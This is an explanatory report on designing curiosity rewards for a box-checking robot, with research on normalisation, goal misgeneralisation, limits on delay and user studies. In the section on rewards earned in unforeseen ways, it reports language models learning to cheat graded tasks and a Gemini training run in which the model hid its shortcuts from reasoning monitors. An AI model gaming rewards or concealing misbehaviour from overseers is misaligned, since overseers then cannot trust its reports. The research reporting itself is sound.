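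Adding up the rewards before normalising would have given direct delivery the positive advantage, as the designer intended. But when rewards differ in scale, adding them first can let one dominate. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained a language model on two rewards, one for agreement among its answers and one for its confidence. Combining them before normalising gave the confidence reward roughly ten times as much influence on training as the agreement reward.

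Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, with one reward for the right output format and another for correct calls. Whether the model learned part of its task at all depended on the normalisation used. The rewards were the same in every row below, and each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Normalisation | Accuracy | Correct format |
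|---|---|---|
| Add up, subtract the average, divide by the standard deviation | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Add up, subtract the average | 29.3% | 0% |
| Normalise each reward separately | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Nobody could have predicted the 0% from the written reward, because the only difference was a division in the training code.

Liu and colleagues also tested how a model responds to changes in the weights. They trained a larger model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with a weight of 1 on correct answers. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Their explanation is that the model maximises the easier reward first, whatever its weight. That may be right, but a perfect optimiser's behaviour can also stay the same until the weight reaches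 a switching point, so the flat response alone doesn't show a failure of learning. When they instead gave the length reward only for correct answers, the share of overlong answers rose steadily as the weight fell.

The effective weights can also change during training. *JudgePanel* (2026) notes that once all the answers in a group score nearly the same on one reward, that reward stops contributing, although its written weight hasn't changed. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) derives a related rule: under separate normalisation, a reward's influence is proportional to the share of groups where it varies at all. For the box-checking robot, the curiosity bonus would stop influencing training once every trial trip visited every box, and would start again when a trip missed one.

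A positive weight can act as a penalty. Olaleye and colleagues designed a correction for rewards that rise and fall together, so that the learner does not count their shared part twice. They tested it on mathematics problems with weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, where the two rewards were nearly identical. The correction gave format a negative effective weight, and the model's format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

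### Policies that agree only in training

Even if the written reward is correct and the training code doesn't change it, several policies can earn the same return in every situation that training covers but behave differently in other situations. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a game in which it runs through an obstacle course to reach a coin, which was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the course. The reward was correctly specified, since it had always been for reaching the coin. Placing the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

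Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*, describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could follow an expert who knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a partner who visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too and collected penalties.

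The box-checking robot could learn the wrong goal in a similar way. If staff at the training site keep each box closed until the robot has checked it and then leave it open, a policy of looking into unknown boxes produces the same trips as a policy of looking into closed ones. In a shop where every box stays closed, the second policy sends the robot back to boxes it already knows, which earns no bonus. Value iteration avoids this because it computes the best action in every state of the model, including states never reached in training.

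Later work on language models shows how hard it is to guess which policy training will produce. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two experiments. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. In August 2026 researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on tasks whose grading it could cheat. It learned to cheat on other graded tasks, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere, unless a prompt told it that it would be graded. The two teams used different models and kinds of training, so the comparison does not identify why bad behaviour spread more widely in the first experiment.

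### Rewards that agents earn in unforeseen ways

A well-trained agent, tested in the right surroundings, can still earn its reward in a way that nobody intended. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* has the broadest recent evidence of this, from simulated robots whose rewards a language model wrote. For one task, pressing a button with a robot arm, the model wrote eight rewards that all passed a check before training. The policies trained on them succeeded in between 0% and 89% of attempts.

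Part of that spread comes from the learner. The researchers chose a modest one because a stronger learner solves several of these tasks under almost any reasonable reward. Comparing the formulas would not have identified the best reward either. The researchers measured the distance between the behaviour each reward favours and the behaviour favoured by the benchmark's own reward. Across ten robot-arm tasks, the correlation between that distance and a reward's rank after training was close to zero (−0.08).

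Two of the researchers also watched recordings of trained robots and rated whether each robot had completed its task and whether it had moved naturally. Of 67 policies for a walking or crawling humanoid robot, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed forward. To check whether training alone was responsible, the researchers wrote two movement programs by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward. The problem is therefore the benchmark's reward, which doesn't require anything a person would recognise as walking.

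The two raters agreed more about completion (a correlation of 0.83) than about naturalness (0.54). Naturalness is a subjective judgement, and ratings from two members of the research team are weak evidence for it. For the humanoid robots, though, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were zero, so other raters would probably have agreed. Low-scoring policies therefore looked unnatural as well, and there is no evidence that a higher score made the movement worse.

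Some faults don't show on a recording. One policy, trained to scratch a patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. In tasks where a robot assists a patient, human ratings of completion had a correlation of only 0.36 with the benchmark's score, compared with 0.78 for simple tasks with a robot arm. Someone who tests a box-checking robot should therefore log how hard it bumps into things.

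Agents can also avoid a penalty in unforeseen ways. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly extended to a language model's written reasoning. The model could reduce the penalty by solving problems honestly or by no longer writing about its shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are proportional to the amount of cheating, the amount of unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled.

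This was a small training run that produced no released model, but Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty did not reach the reasoning. In that run, the model wrote about cheating roughly as often at the end as at the start. OpenAI had reported the same effect in 2025, when penalising a model's "bad thoughts" led it to hide its intentions but did not stop most of the misbehaviour. If a designer deducts a point for every unrequested box that the robot mentions in its report, the robot might look into just as many boxes and leave them out.

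### Running the comparison

Before training, the designer saves the calculated plan's box order, delay and return. After training, the designer calculates the robot's average return using the weights as written, even if the training code changed them, and compares it with the plan's return.

| Trained robot's return | Boxes checked | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Below the calculated best | Different | The learner has not found the best plan, or the training code changed the weights |
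| Equal | Same | The calculation holds in this room |
| Equal | Different | Two plans tie, so the weights are at a switching point |
| Above the calculated best | Any | The model of the room is wrong, or the robot has found a trick that the model leaves out |

If the model is right, no policy can beat the calculated best on average, so a return above it needs an explanation. If the return is too low and the code normalises the rewards, the designer can log the standard deviation of each reward term, divide each weight by the standard deviation of its term and repeat the calculation. In the example with a step cost of 0.4, the repeated calculation correctly predicts the full tour. The standard deviations change as the robot learns, so measuring them once at the start is not enough.

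One training run is not enough either, because runs that start from different random seeds can end in different policies. If one run in five produces a robot that tours the room, a designer who trains with five seeds has a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) of never seeing it. The chance falls to 11% with ten seeds and about 4% with 14. The designer should keep a separate list of boxes for each seed.

The designer should also train networks of several sizes, including at least one larger than the robot will use, and train some of them for much longer than planned. If the larger networks start making detours that the smaller ones did not, a later upgrade could bring the same change to the user's robot. The calculated plan shows how the behaviour is likely to change, since a more capable learner should come closer to that plan.

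The designer should next test the robot in new rooms that vary whatever stayed constant during training, such as the lids, the order of the box numbers or the position of the table. Changing one of these at a time shows which of them the robot was relying on. The designer has to recalculate the best plan for each room, since a robot that skips a distant box may be following the plan that earns the most reward.

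The robot's behaviour has to be recorded independently of the reward, for example by a ceiling camera, so that the robot gains nothing by leaving boxes out of its own log. Comparing two records by computer can be difficult. Pan and colleagues tested three programs that flag a policy when its choices differ too much from those of a trusted one, and each did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one of five sets of policies. Their programs compared probabilities of actions in complicated simulations, whereas in the box room the designer can use the calculated plan as the trusted policy and only has to compare two short lists of boxes.

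A storeroom with 80 boxes has too many states for value iteration, but the designer can close off all but three of the boxes and run the comparison there. Changes made by the training code usually show up in the small room too. For example, with three detours of 4 steps, separate normalisation still moves the switching point from 0.25 to 1. Some faults will appear only in the full room, such as a tour that is too long for a small network to learn.

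## Limiting how far curiosity can delay the task

A robot that behaves exactly as its designer calculated can still keep people waiting too long, as with the full tour that makes a report 28 steps late. The designer can shrink the curiosity bonus, rewrite it so that it cancels out, replace its weight with a limit, or restrict exploration by rules outside the reward. The user mainly needs to know the longest delay to expect, but several methods that work well in training can't provide it.

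### Tuning and fading the bonus

The simplest remedy is a smaller bonus, but the right size varies from task to task. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, trained agents on several Atari video games with different weights on a random network distillation bonus. No single weight worked well in every game. A bonus about as large as the game's own reward raised scores a lot in *James Bond* and lowered them in *Yars' Revenge*. The type of game was also a poor guide to the right weight. Researchers regard *James Bond* as needing little exploration, but a large bonus worked better there than a small one.

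Steering a robot away from novelty can also go too far. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Diffuser*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross mazes by imitating recorded runs. They used random network distillation in reverse to favour plans that resembled the recordings. As they increased the weight on familiarity, the success rate rose and then fell, because a robot with too much weight on familiarity stays near familiar states without finishing the task.

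*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that learns a separate weight for each state:

$$\bar r_t = r^e_t + \alpha\,\beta(s_t)\,r^i_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fixed overall scale, and a small neural network sets $\beta(s_t)$. Training raises $\beta$ in states where a large bonus tends to precede a large task reward, and lowers it elsewhere. The researchers compared this method with five fixed weights in five small grid worlds. In four of them, which involved doors, keys or boxes, the method generally learned faster and more steadily. The fifth was a large empty room where the task reward was so rare that training had almost nothing to correlate with the bonus. There $\beta$ stayed near its starting value, and the method had no clear advantage.

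The method limits $\beta$ to between 0.1 and 2. If each box earned a bonus of 1 before being multiplied by $\beta$, the step cost at which the robot gives up its tour could be anywhere from 0.025 to 0.5. At a step cost of 0.1, the designer would not know until training ended whether the robot makes any detours.

Designers can also fade the bonus on a schedule. Caron and colleagues write the weight as $\eta_t$, which can shrink during training. Even if the bonus fades gradually, the delay may shorten abruptly. With detours of 4 steps and a penalty of 0.1 per step, the best plan is the full tour until the bonus falls from 1 to 0.4, and direct delivery after that. With detours of 1 to 7 steps, the best plan leaves out the furthest box once the bonus falls to 0.7 and the nearest once it falls to 0.1.

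Once the bonus reaches zero, the best plan has no detours, but the robot may also lose abilities that depended on exploring. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, faded a bonus to zero over the first half of training on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped rapidly as the bonus neared zero and never recovered. In contrast, Chen and colleagues found that fading the bonus outperformed keeping it constant across 61 Atari games. *Montezuma's Revenge* is an extreme case because an agent rarely scores in it without exploring.

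### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential-based shaping, whose hints leave the ranking of plans unchanged. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be higher the closer the robot is to the requested box. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

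Over a trip of three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

However long the trip, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The remaining $-\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on where the trip starts, which is the same for every plan. The other term depends on where the trip ends, so the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero. Every plan's total reward then changes by the same amount, so the best plan does not change.

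Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner makes the same updates whether it receives these extra rewards or starts with the potentials added to its estimates of the actions' values. The shaping therefore acts as a first guess, which experience can correct. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

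Without discounting, the fixed bonus in the box room nearly qualifies as potential-based shaping. If the potential is the number of boxes the robot knows, looking into a new box raises it by 1, which equals the bonus. But no deduction returns the potential to zero at the end. If the designer deducted, at delivery, one point for every box the robot knew, the tour would earn nothing extra, and any step cost above zero would make direct delivery the best plan.

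Most novelty bonuses are further from the required form, because they depend on everything the agent has seen and not just on the states before and after a move. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to convert them. The agent receives its bonus $F_n$ as usual until the last step of the episode, numbered $N-1$, when it receives

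$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n$$

At the end of each episode, the method subtracts the full curiosity bonus the agent earned, adjusted for discounting. The subtraction is deliberately delayed so that the agent still follows the bonus early in training, before it has learned that the bonus will be taken back. In one version, Forbes and colleagues also subtracted the average bonus at each step, so that the agent would not learn to treat the end of every episode as a heavy penalty.

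They tested this version in a grid world where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With the largest of three bonuses, the agent settled on a successful policy after 1.26 million training steps and then took 51 steps per episode. With the unconverted bonus, it needed 6.07 million training steps and then took 62 steps per episode. Without a bonus, it almost never reached the goal. With the smallest bonus, the unconverted version learned fastest, so the conversion doesn't always speed up training.

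The conversion fails in long episodes. When Forbes, Wang and colleagues tried it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent never scored a point. They ran each version only once, but the formula explains the result. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, a bonus of 1 at the first step leads to a deduction of about 23,000 at the last step. For the robot's 34-step tour, the deduction would be 1.39. Their new method estimates the task reward and the bonus separately, and adjusts the bonus only where it would make the agent prefer a worse action for the task. They proved that this preserves the best policy if the estimates are accurate and training settles on a stable policy. A version that phased in the adjustment during training scored significantly higher than the plain bonus over 20 runs of each ($p = 0.038$).

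*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) lets the potential depend on the agent's whole history, so that it can measure what the agent has learned. The paper proves that if such a potential never falls and has an upper limit, the bonus's distortion of the agent's choices shrinks towards zero during training. The potential eventually has almost no room left to rise, so no plan can gain much by raising it. In one test, an agent faced 100 levers, only one of which paid out, and its potential was the number of different levers it had tried. It tried more levers than an agent without a bonus and still settled on the right one. An agent with a bonus for varying its choices kept returning to the wrong levers.

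In the box room, the number of boxes the robot has ever checked meets both conditions. If the robot remembers what it has seen, curiosity can delay all its users combined by at most 28 steps, though the whole delay might fall on the first request. Daily restocking removes this guarantee, because a count of the boxes whose contents the robot knows would fall overnight, and a count of every new discovery would have no upper limit.

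Shaping is a good choice for a robot that should not explore for its own sake once it is trained. A designer who wants the trained robot to make short detours needs a different method, because methods that preserve the best policy for the task remove short detours as well as long ones. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) adds that training may fail to find the best policy even when a method leaves it unchanged.

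### A limit in place of a weight

Chen and colleagues' method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), replaces the fixed weight with a requirement that the curious agent earn as much task reward as an agent trained only on that reward.

1. The program trains two policies. One learns from the task reward alone. The mixed policy learns from the curiosity bonus plus the task reward multiplied by $1 + \alpha$.
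2. The program trains one policy until progress stalls and then switches to the other. Each learns from experience that the other collects, so the task-only policy can benefit from what the curious one finds.
3. After each round of training the mixed policy, the program estimates how much task reward the two policies earn and updates the multiplier $\alpha$:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \eta\,\big[J_E(\pi_{\text{mixed}}) - J_E(\pi_{\text{task}})\big]$$

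Here $J_E$ is the expected task return and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If the mixed policy has a lower expected task return than the task-only policy, $\alpha$ rises and the task counts for more. If its return is higher, $\alpha$ falls and curiosity has more influence.

Chen and colleagues estimated that, across 61 Atari games, an agent with an ordinary curiosity bonus had a 49% chance of scoring higher than one trained on the task reward alone, while an agent using EIPO had a 65% chance. EIPO also had a 59% chance of beating a bonus that fades on a schedule. The multiplier rose during training in most games but fell in some. In *Carnival*, a late fall that a fixed schedule would have missed came with a jump in the score. The gains were less consistent with a different curiosity bonus, so EIPO may still need some tuning.

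In the box room, EIPO would either allow any delay or forbid all of it. If the task reward is 10 no matter when the report arrives, the full tour satisfies the condition. Every plan then earns the same task reward, so $\alpha$ has no effect. If the designer applies a discount factor of 0.99, direct delivery is worth 9.51 and the tour 7.18. The tour then breaks the condition, but so does a detour to a single box.

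Lee and colleagues' method is a simpler relative of EIPO designed for hand-written helper rewards. It requires the agent to do at least as well at the task as an agent trained on the helper reward alone. This is useful when the helper reward already leads to decent task performance, as in the robot simulations they tested. For the box-checking robot, it would guarantee almost nothing, since a robot trained only on curiosity might never deliver a report.

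A designer can instead state the acceptable delay directly. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for the power an underwater robot uses. Its multiplier follows the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)$$

within fixed bounds. $\hat J_c$ is the robot's average power use in the latest batch of experience and $d$ is its budget. For the box-checking robot, these would be the average delay and the largest average the designer accepts. Training then searches for the weight, and the designer only has to choose a number of steps, which a user can understand.

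A limit on average promptness does not guarantee promptness on every trip, though. The three plans from before have these scores for promptness and information: direct delivery (10, 0), one short detour (4, 4) and the full tour (0, 10). Maximising information with a promptness of at least 4 on every trip selects the short detour, which no choice of weights can do. But the standard form of such a constraint, given in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), limits only the expected total. A robot that delivers directly on 40% of trips and makes the full tour on 60% has an average promptness of 4 and an average information score of 6. It meets the limit and gathers more information on average than the short detour, although most users wait for a full tour.

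*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) instead limits the probability of going over budget, with a separate multiplier for each budget. This amounts to a fixed penalty for every trip that exceeds the limit, by however much. In the example, a penalty above 6 reduces the tour's score to below 4, making the short detour the best plan. A designer could then promise that at most 5% of reports will miss a stated deadline, but could not say how late those reports will be.

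The robot has to track the time it has left if the limit is to hold on every trip. The designer adds the number of remaining steps to the state and removes any action that would make it impossible to report by the deadline. In the box room, direct delivery takes 6 steps, so a limit of 10 extra steps means a deadline of 16. Tracking the remaining steps multiplies the 18,432 states by 17, to about 313,000, which is still manageable for value iteration. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the robot would check two extra boxes if each detour takes 4 steps, and the four nearest if the detours take 1 to 7 steps.

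The calculation has to use the longest time each trip could take. If people in the aisles can stretch a 4-step detour to 8 steps, the robot has time for only one detour. A blocked aisle can also delay direct delivery, and limiting curiosity does not prevent that.

### Rules outside the reward

A designer can limit the delay without changing the reward by restricting when, where or how the robot explores. Walker and colleagues suggest letting it explore only when no request is waiting, which spares users most of the delay. A request can still arrive while the robot is exploring. In the room with the alcove, the robot might need 2 steps to finish checking a box and 7 to drive out, so the user would wait at most 9 extra steps. Under this rule, a robot that always has a request waiting would never explore.

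Another rule lets the robot choose only among actions that suit the task. Liu, Doering and colleagues, in *Personalizing crowdsourced human-robot interaction through curiosity-driven learning*, built a shopkeeper robot this way for a simulated camera shop. A neural network learned from recordings of people acting as shopkeepers and customers, and it estimates how appropriate each possible action is at a given moment. The robot considers only the most appropriate few. For each of these, a second network predicts what the customer might do next, and the robot is more curious about an action when the customer's response is harder to predict. It then picks the action with the highest score:

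$$\text{Utility} = (1-\beta)\cdot\text{Appropriateness} + \beta\cdot\text{Curiosity}$$

The second network keeps learning during the conversation, so the robot responds differently to different customers. When a customer who had asked many questions said "Okay", the robot suggested picking up the camera and taking a few shots. When a customer who had shown little interest said the same thing, it offered to answer any further questions and went back to the counter.

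Doering, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Curiosity did not kill the robot*, tested the robot in a user study. Participants found it significantly more interesting and better overall than a version without curiosity, and rated the variety in its behaviour as more humanlike. These ratings are of the robot's manner, so they don't show whether customers got what they came for any sooner.

The shortlist protects against a badly chosen weight. Even with $\beta$ at 1, where only curiosity counts, the robot can't say goodbye to a customer who has just walked in, provided the first network has ranked the actions sensibly. But the robot can still say any number of suitable things, so the shortlist doesn't limit the length of the conversation. A shortlist of boxes does limit the delay, because the robot has no reason to check a box twice. If it may look only into the two nearest boxes, with detours of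 1 and 2 steps, its report is at most 3 steps late.

The robot can also ask the user before exploring. It might offer to check three more boxes, say that this will take 12 steps, and deliver directly if nobody answers. The user then knows the delay before accepting it, but gets a question on every trip. The home robots that Patel and Chernova describe may have nobody at home to ask.

| Remedy | Longest delay the designer can state in advance | Main cost |
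|---|---|---|
| Tuned weight | The calculated one, if the room matches the model and training finds the best plan | A change in the room can move the switching point |
| Bonus faded to zero | None after fading, if training finds the best plan | Possible loss of skills that depended on exploring |
| Potential-based shaping | None, if training finds the best plan | No detours, even useful ones |
| Limit on the average | No longest delay, only an average | Some users may wait for a full tour |
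| Limit on the probability of being late | A deadline that most reports meet | No limit on the remaining reports |
| Deadline on every trip | The deadline, if the longest drive times are right | Fewer detours, because the robot plans for slow drives |
| Exploring only when idle | The time to finish a check and drive back | No exploration when requests never stop |
| Shortlist of boxes | The total length of the permitted detours | The robot never looks into the other boxes unless somebody asks |
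| Asking first | The delay the user agreed to | An interruption on every trip |

### What a strict limit gives up

A limit that protects the current user can make later users wait longer. Lidayan and colleagues raise a related objection to deducting the bonus at the end of each episode, because what an agent has learned keeps some of its value after the episode ends. For example, a robot that already knows what is in box 3 can answer the next question about it from the table.

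The box room allows a rough estimate of how much time checking boxes in advance can save. Suppose a direct trip to any box takes 6 steps, and reporting on a box the robot already knows takes 1. Each box checked in advance then saves 5 steps the first time somebody asks for it. If each detour takes 4 steps, checking all seven boxes delays the current user by 28 steps and can save later users up to 35. This saves time overall only if later users ask for at least six of the seven boxes before the contents change.

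A long tour is even less worthwhile when the detours range from 1 to 7 steps. Checking the two furthest boxes adds 6 and 7 steps, and neither can save more than 5. The four nearest can all be worth checking and together add 10 steps, so a limit of 10 extra steps gives up no net saving in this room. A limit of 3 allows only the two nearest boxes and gives up a net saving of at most 3 steps.

This estimate includes only time. If one of the boxes might hold a leaking battery, finding it early could be worth far more than 28 steps, and a strict limit could leave it undiscovered for weeks. A designer worried about this can keep the limit on ordinary requests and schedule one full tour each morning before the first user arrives.

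## Testing the behaviour on people

Limiting the delay lets a designer predict how late a report can be, but not what users will think of a robot that stops at boxes they never asked about. Walker and colleagues set out to measure this, and several later studies build on their work. People easily recognise a curious robot and tend to think less of it while it has a job to do, although hardly anyone in these studies was waiting for the job to finish.

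### One extra box

Walker and colleagues filmed the Kuri in their box room and ran three online experiments with 264 people in total. Each person watched four or five videos in a random order and rated the robot after each one on five-point scales between opposite words. Six scales, such as incompetent–competent and inefficient–efficient, made up a competence score. Three more, such as incurious–curious, made up a curiosity score. The robot had a different colour tint in each video so that viewers would treat it as a different robot.

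In every video the robot carries out the user's request, and the versions differ in what else it does or says.

| Experiment | What the robot does | Competence | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (72 people) | Checks only the requested box | 4.30 | 3.10 |
| | Then checks a nearby box | 3.67 | 3.76 |
| | Then checks a distant box | 3.46 | 3.59 |
| | Checks the nearby box first | 3.60 | 3.64 |
| 2 (72 people) | Checks only the requested box | 4.27 | 3.24 |
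| | Then checks a nearby box | 3.56 | 3.97 |
| | The same, and the user asks for that box next | 3.79 | 3.86 |
| | Then checks a bin | 3.82 | 3.54 |
| 3 (120 people) | Checks only the requested box | 4.36 | 2.80 |
| | Then checks a nearby box and doesn't mention it | 3.42 | 3.98 |
| | The same, but reports what was in it | 3.53 | 4.10 |
| | The same, but says it was curious | 3.58 | 4.42 |
| | The same, but says it thought this would be useful to know | 3.76 | 4.23 |

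In the first experiment, one extra stop at the nearby box lowered the robot's competence score by 0.63 and raised its curiosity score by 0.66. Making the extra stop further away, or before the requested one, made no significant difference to either score. However, the robot that went to the distant box scored 0.21 lower on competence than the one that stayed nearby, which was close to significant (p = 0.053, against the usual threshold of 0.05). A larger experiment might have found that people mind a long detour more than a short one.

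No video shows more than one off-task stop. The reward model behind the videos can also produce a robot that looks into every box before it reports, but these experiments did not test how people would judge that robot. Multiplying the loss in score from one stop by seven would not give a usable estimate, because the result would fall below the bottom of the scale.

The fall in competence ratings is also partly due to the questions used. Viewers rated the robot on six word pairs, including one for efficiency and one for focus. A robot that makes an extra stop is less efficient at its assigned task, so viewers who mark it down for this are describing it accurately. Even with the detour, the average score stayed above the middle of the scale.

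Some of the viewers' comments are more worrying than the scores. A few people thought the extra stop was a malfunction, and one couldn't tell whether the robot was reporting on the box the user had asked about or the last one it had looked into. The trip's only purpose is to produce that report, so a detour that makes users doubt it is a bigger problem than the extra time. Other viewers liked the same behaviour. One approved of a stop on the way to the requested box because the robot was passing anyway, and another thought the robot that made no detour had missed an opportunity.

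### Payoffs and explanations

The second experiment tested whether a visible benefit would help. After each trip, the user in the video puts the number of the next box on a whiteboard, and in one version this is the box the robot has just looked into. The robot behaved identically in both versions. Its competence rating was 3.79 in this version and 3.56 in the other, so the visible benefit recovered about a third of the loss. Some viewers credited the robot with thinking ahead, and others suspected luck.

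The robot that inspected a bin scored about the same on competence as the one with the payoff. Descriptions of the bin video suggest that many viewers may not have noticed the bin, and so may not have seen a detour. The score therefore probably doesn't mean that people approved of the inspection.

A designer can decide what the robot says about a detour, though not whether the next request will match it. In the third experiment, reporting the contents of the extra box made no significant difference to competence. Saying "because I was curious" raised competence significantly, by 0.16 compared with saying nothing, but the robot did no better than one that only reported the contents. An appeal to usefulness raised competence by 0.34, just over a third of the loss caused by the detour, which left that robot 0.60 below the one that made no detour.

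The explanations also had side effects. The robot that said it was curious got the highest curiosity score, and people found it more humanlike than the robots that gave no reason, but also more intrusive than the robot that appealed to usefulness. People liked all the robots that made a detour less than the one that didn't, regardless of what the detouring robots said.

The most effective explanation would be untrue for a robot with the fixed bonus, which takes no account of usefulness. To use it honestly, a designer would have to give the bonus only for boxes that users are likely to ask about. Viewers saw each robot make one trip and could not check its explanation, but someone who hears it every day will find out how often the information is useful.

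These were staged scenes with a single robot and a single kind of task. The user in the video works at a laptop without looking up, and Walker and colleagues controlled the length of comparable clips, so neither the user nor the viewers had much reason to feel impatient. That probably makes the penalty too small. But viewers also saw the detours alongside a robot that did exactly as it was told, which may have made the penalty too large, since real users often have only one robot and can't make that comparison.

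### Longer detours, on duty and off duty

Two master's-thesis experiments tested more than a single extra stop. For *The Case of the Curious Robot*, Weatherwax (2021) worked with a professional animator to make videos of a Kuri robot delivering post in an office. The robot passes a box on the floor of a corridor and shows one of four levels of interest in it. In half of the videos, the robot is on duty because somebody has just asked it to collect a letter. In the other half, it has finished its delivery and is going back to its charger.

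Thirty people took part. Each saw all four levels, either on duty or off duty, and rated the robot on seven-point scales.

| What the robot does at the box | Length of video | Curiosity, both groups | Competence on duty | Competence off duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers round it | 31 s | 3.50 | 5.88 | 5.31 |
| Slows down and looks | 38 s | 4.53 | 6.18 | 5.54 |
| Circles it, with three pauses | 56 s | 6.00 | 5.12 | 4.69 |
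| Circles it twice, with seven pauses | 126 s | 5.67 | 3.29 | 4.46 |

The robot seemed more curious when it slowed down to look, with no measurable drop in its competence score. A designer who only wants the robot to appear curious can therefore have it turn its head, which takes a few seconds, rather than travel to another box, which takes much longer. In the longest inspection, the robot went round the box a second time. People did not find it any more curious for doing so, and its competence score fell sharply.

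Competence ratings fell much more for the robot on duty, by 2.59 points between the lowest and highest levels, compared with 0.85 for the off-duty robot. Liking also fell, from 5.82 to 3.94 on duty and from 6.04 to 5.12 off duty. Letting a robot explore only when it is idle therefore seems to protect people's opinion of it as well as their time, but only partly, since the off-duty robot also seemed less competent when it spent a long time at the box.

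It is hard to tell how much of this is due to curiosity and how much to time. The longest video is four times as long as the shortest. Weatherwax tried to make the videos equal in length, but the extra footage showed the robot idling or moving erratically, which would have created a different problem. Still, if only delay mattered, the off-duty robot should have lost almost nothing, since nobody was waiting for it to reach its charger. People may find it strange for a robot to circle a box twice even when nobody is waiting. The 30 participants were split between two groups, so the sizes of these differences are rough estimates.

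Weatherwax then tested whether the right description could prepare people for the behaviour. Sixty-four new participants read that they would see a "curious", a "learning" or an "autonomous" robot, then watched the on-duty videos. They rated from 1 to 5 how well each robot matched their expectations.

| Description | Steers round the box | Slows and looks | Circles once | Circles twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
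| Curious | 1.95 | 3.24 | 4.05 | 3.86 |
| Learning | 3.38 | 3.86 | 3.29 | 2.48 |
| Autonomous | 4.36 | 4.41 | 3.36 | 3.09 |

The word used to describe the robot changed what participants expected it to do. Researchers often use "curious" and "learning" almost interchangeably, but these participants expected a learning robot to glance at the box and move on. A combined score for how well they thought the robot did its job, covering focus, competence, obedience and similar qualities, fell from 6.44 to 4.31 across the four levels, and the description had no significant effect on it. People who were told to expect a curious robot thought it was doing its job badly even when it behaved as they expected.

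The written comments suggest why. When the robot lingered, some participants thought it was confused or even stupid. Others thought it understood the request but chose to put its own interests first, and one complained of its "audacity". An explanation might reassure people who think the robot is confused, but it may not help with those who think it is disobedient, and "I was curious" could even confirm their suspicion.

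### Where people enjoyed a curious robot

The most favourable results come from people who dealt with a robot in person. In *Investigating LLM-Driven Curiosity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Leusmann, Belardinelli and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to make either a mushroom pizza or a gin and tonic with a two-armed robot. A language model controlled what the robot said and did. Each person worked with the robot twice, and the model's instructions made it curious in only one of the sessions.

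The curious robot asked people's names and what they liked on their pizza. It also poked an opaque bottle to find out whether anything was left in it, shook a closed container to hear what was inside, and looked in once somebody had taken off the lid. These actions made sessions about 50% longer, at an average of 9 minutes 55 seconds with the curious robot and 6 minutes 39 seconds with the other. Participants also rated their effort higher with the curious robot (6.40 versus 4.85).

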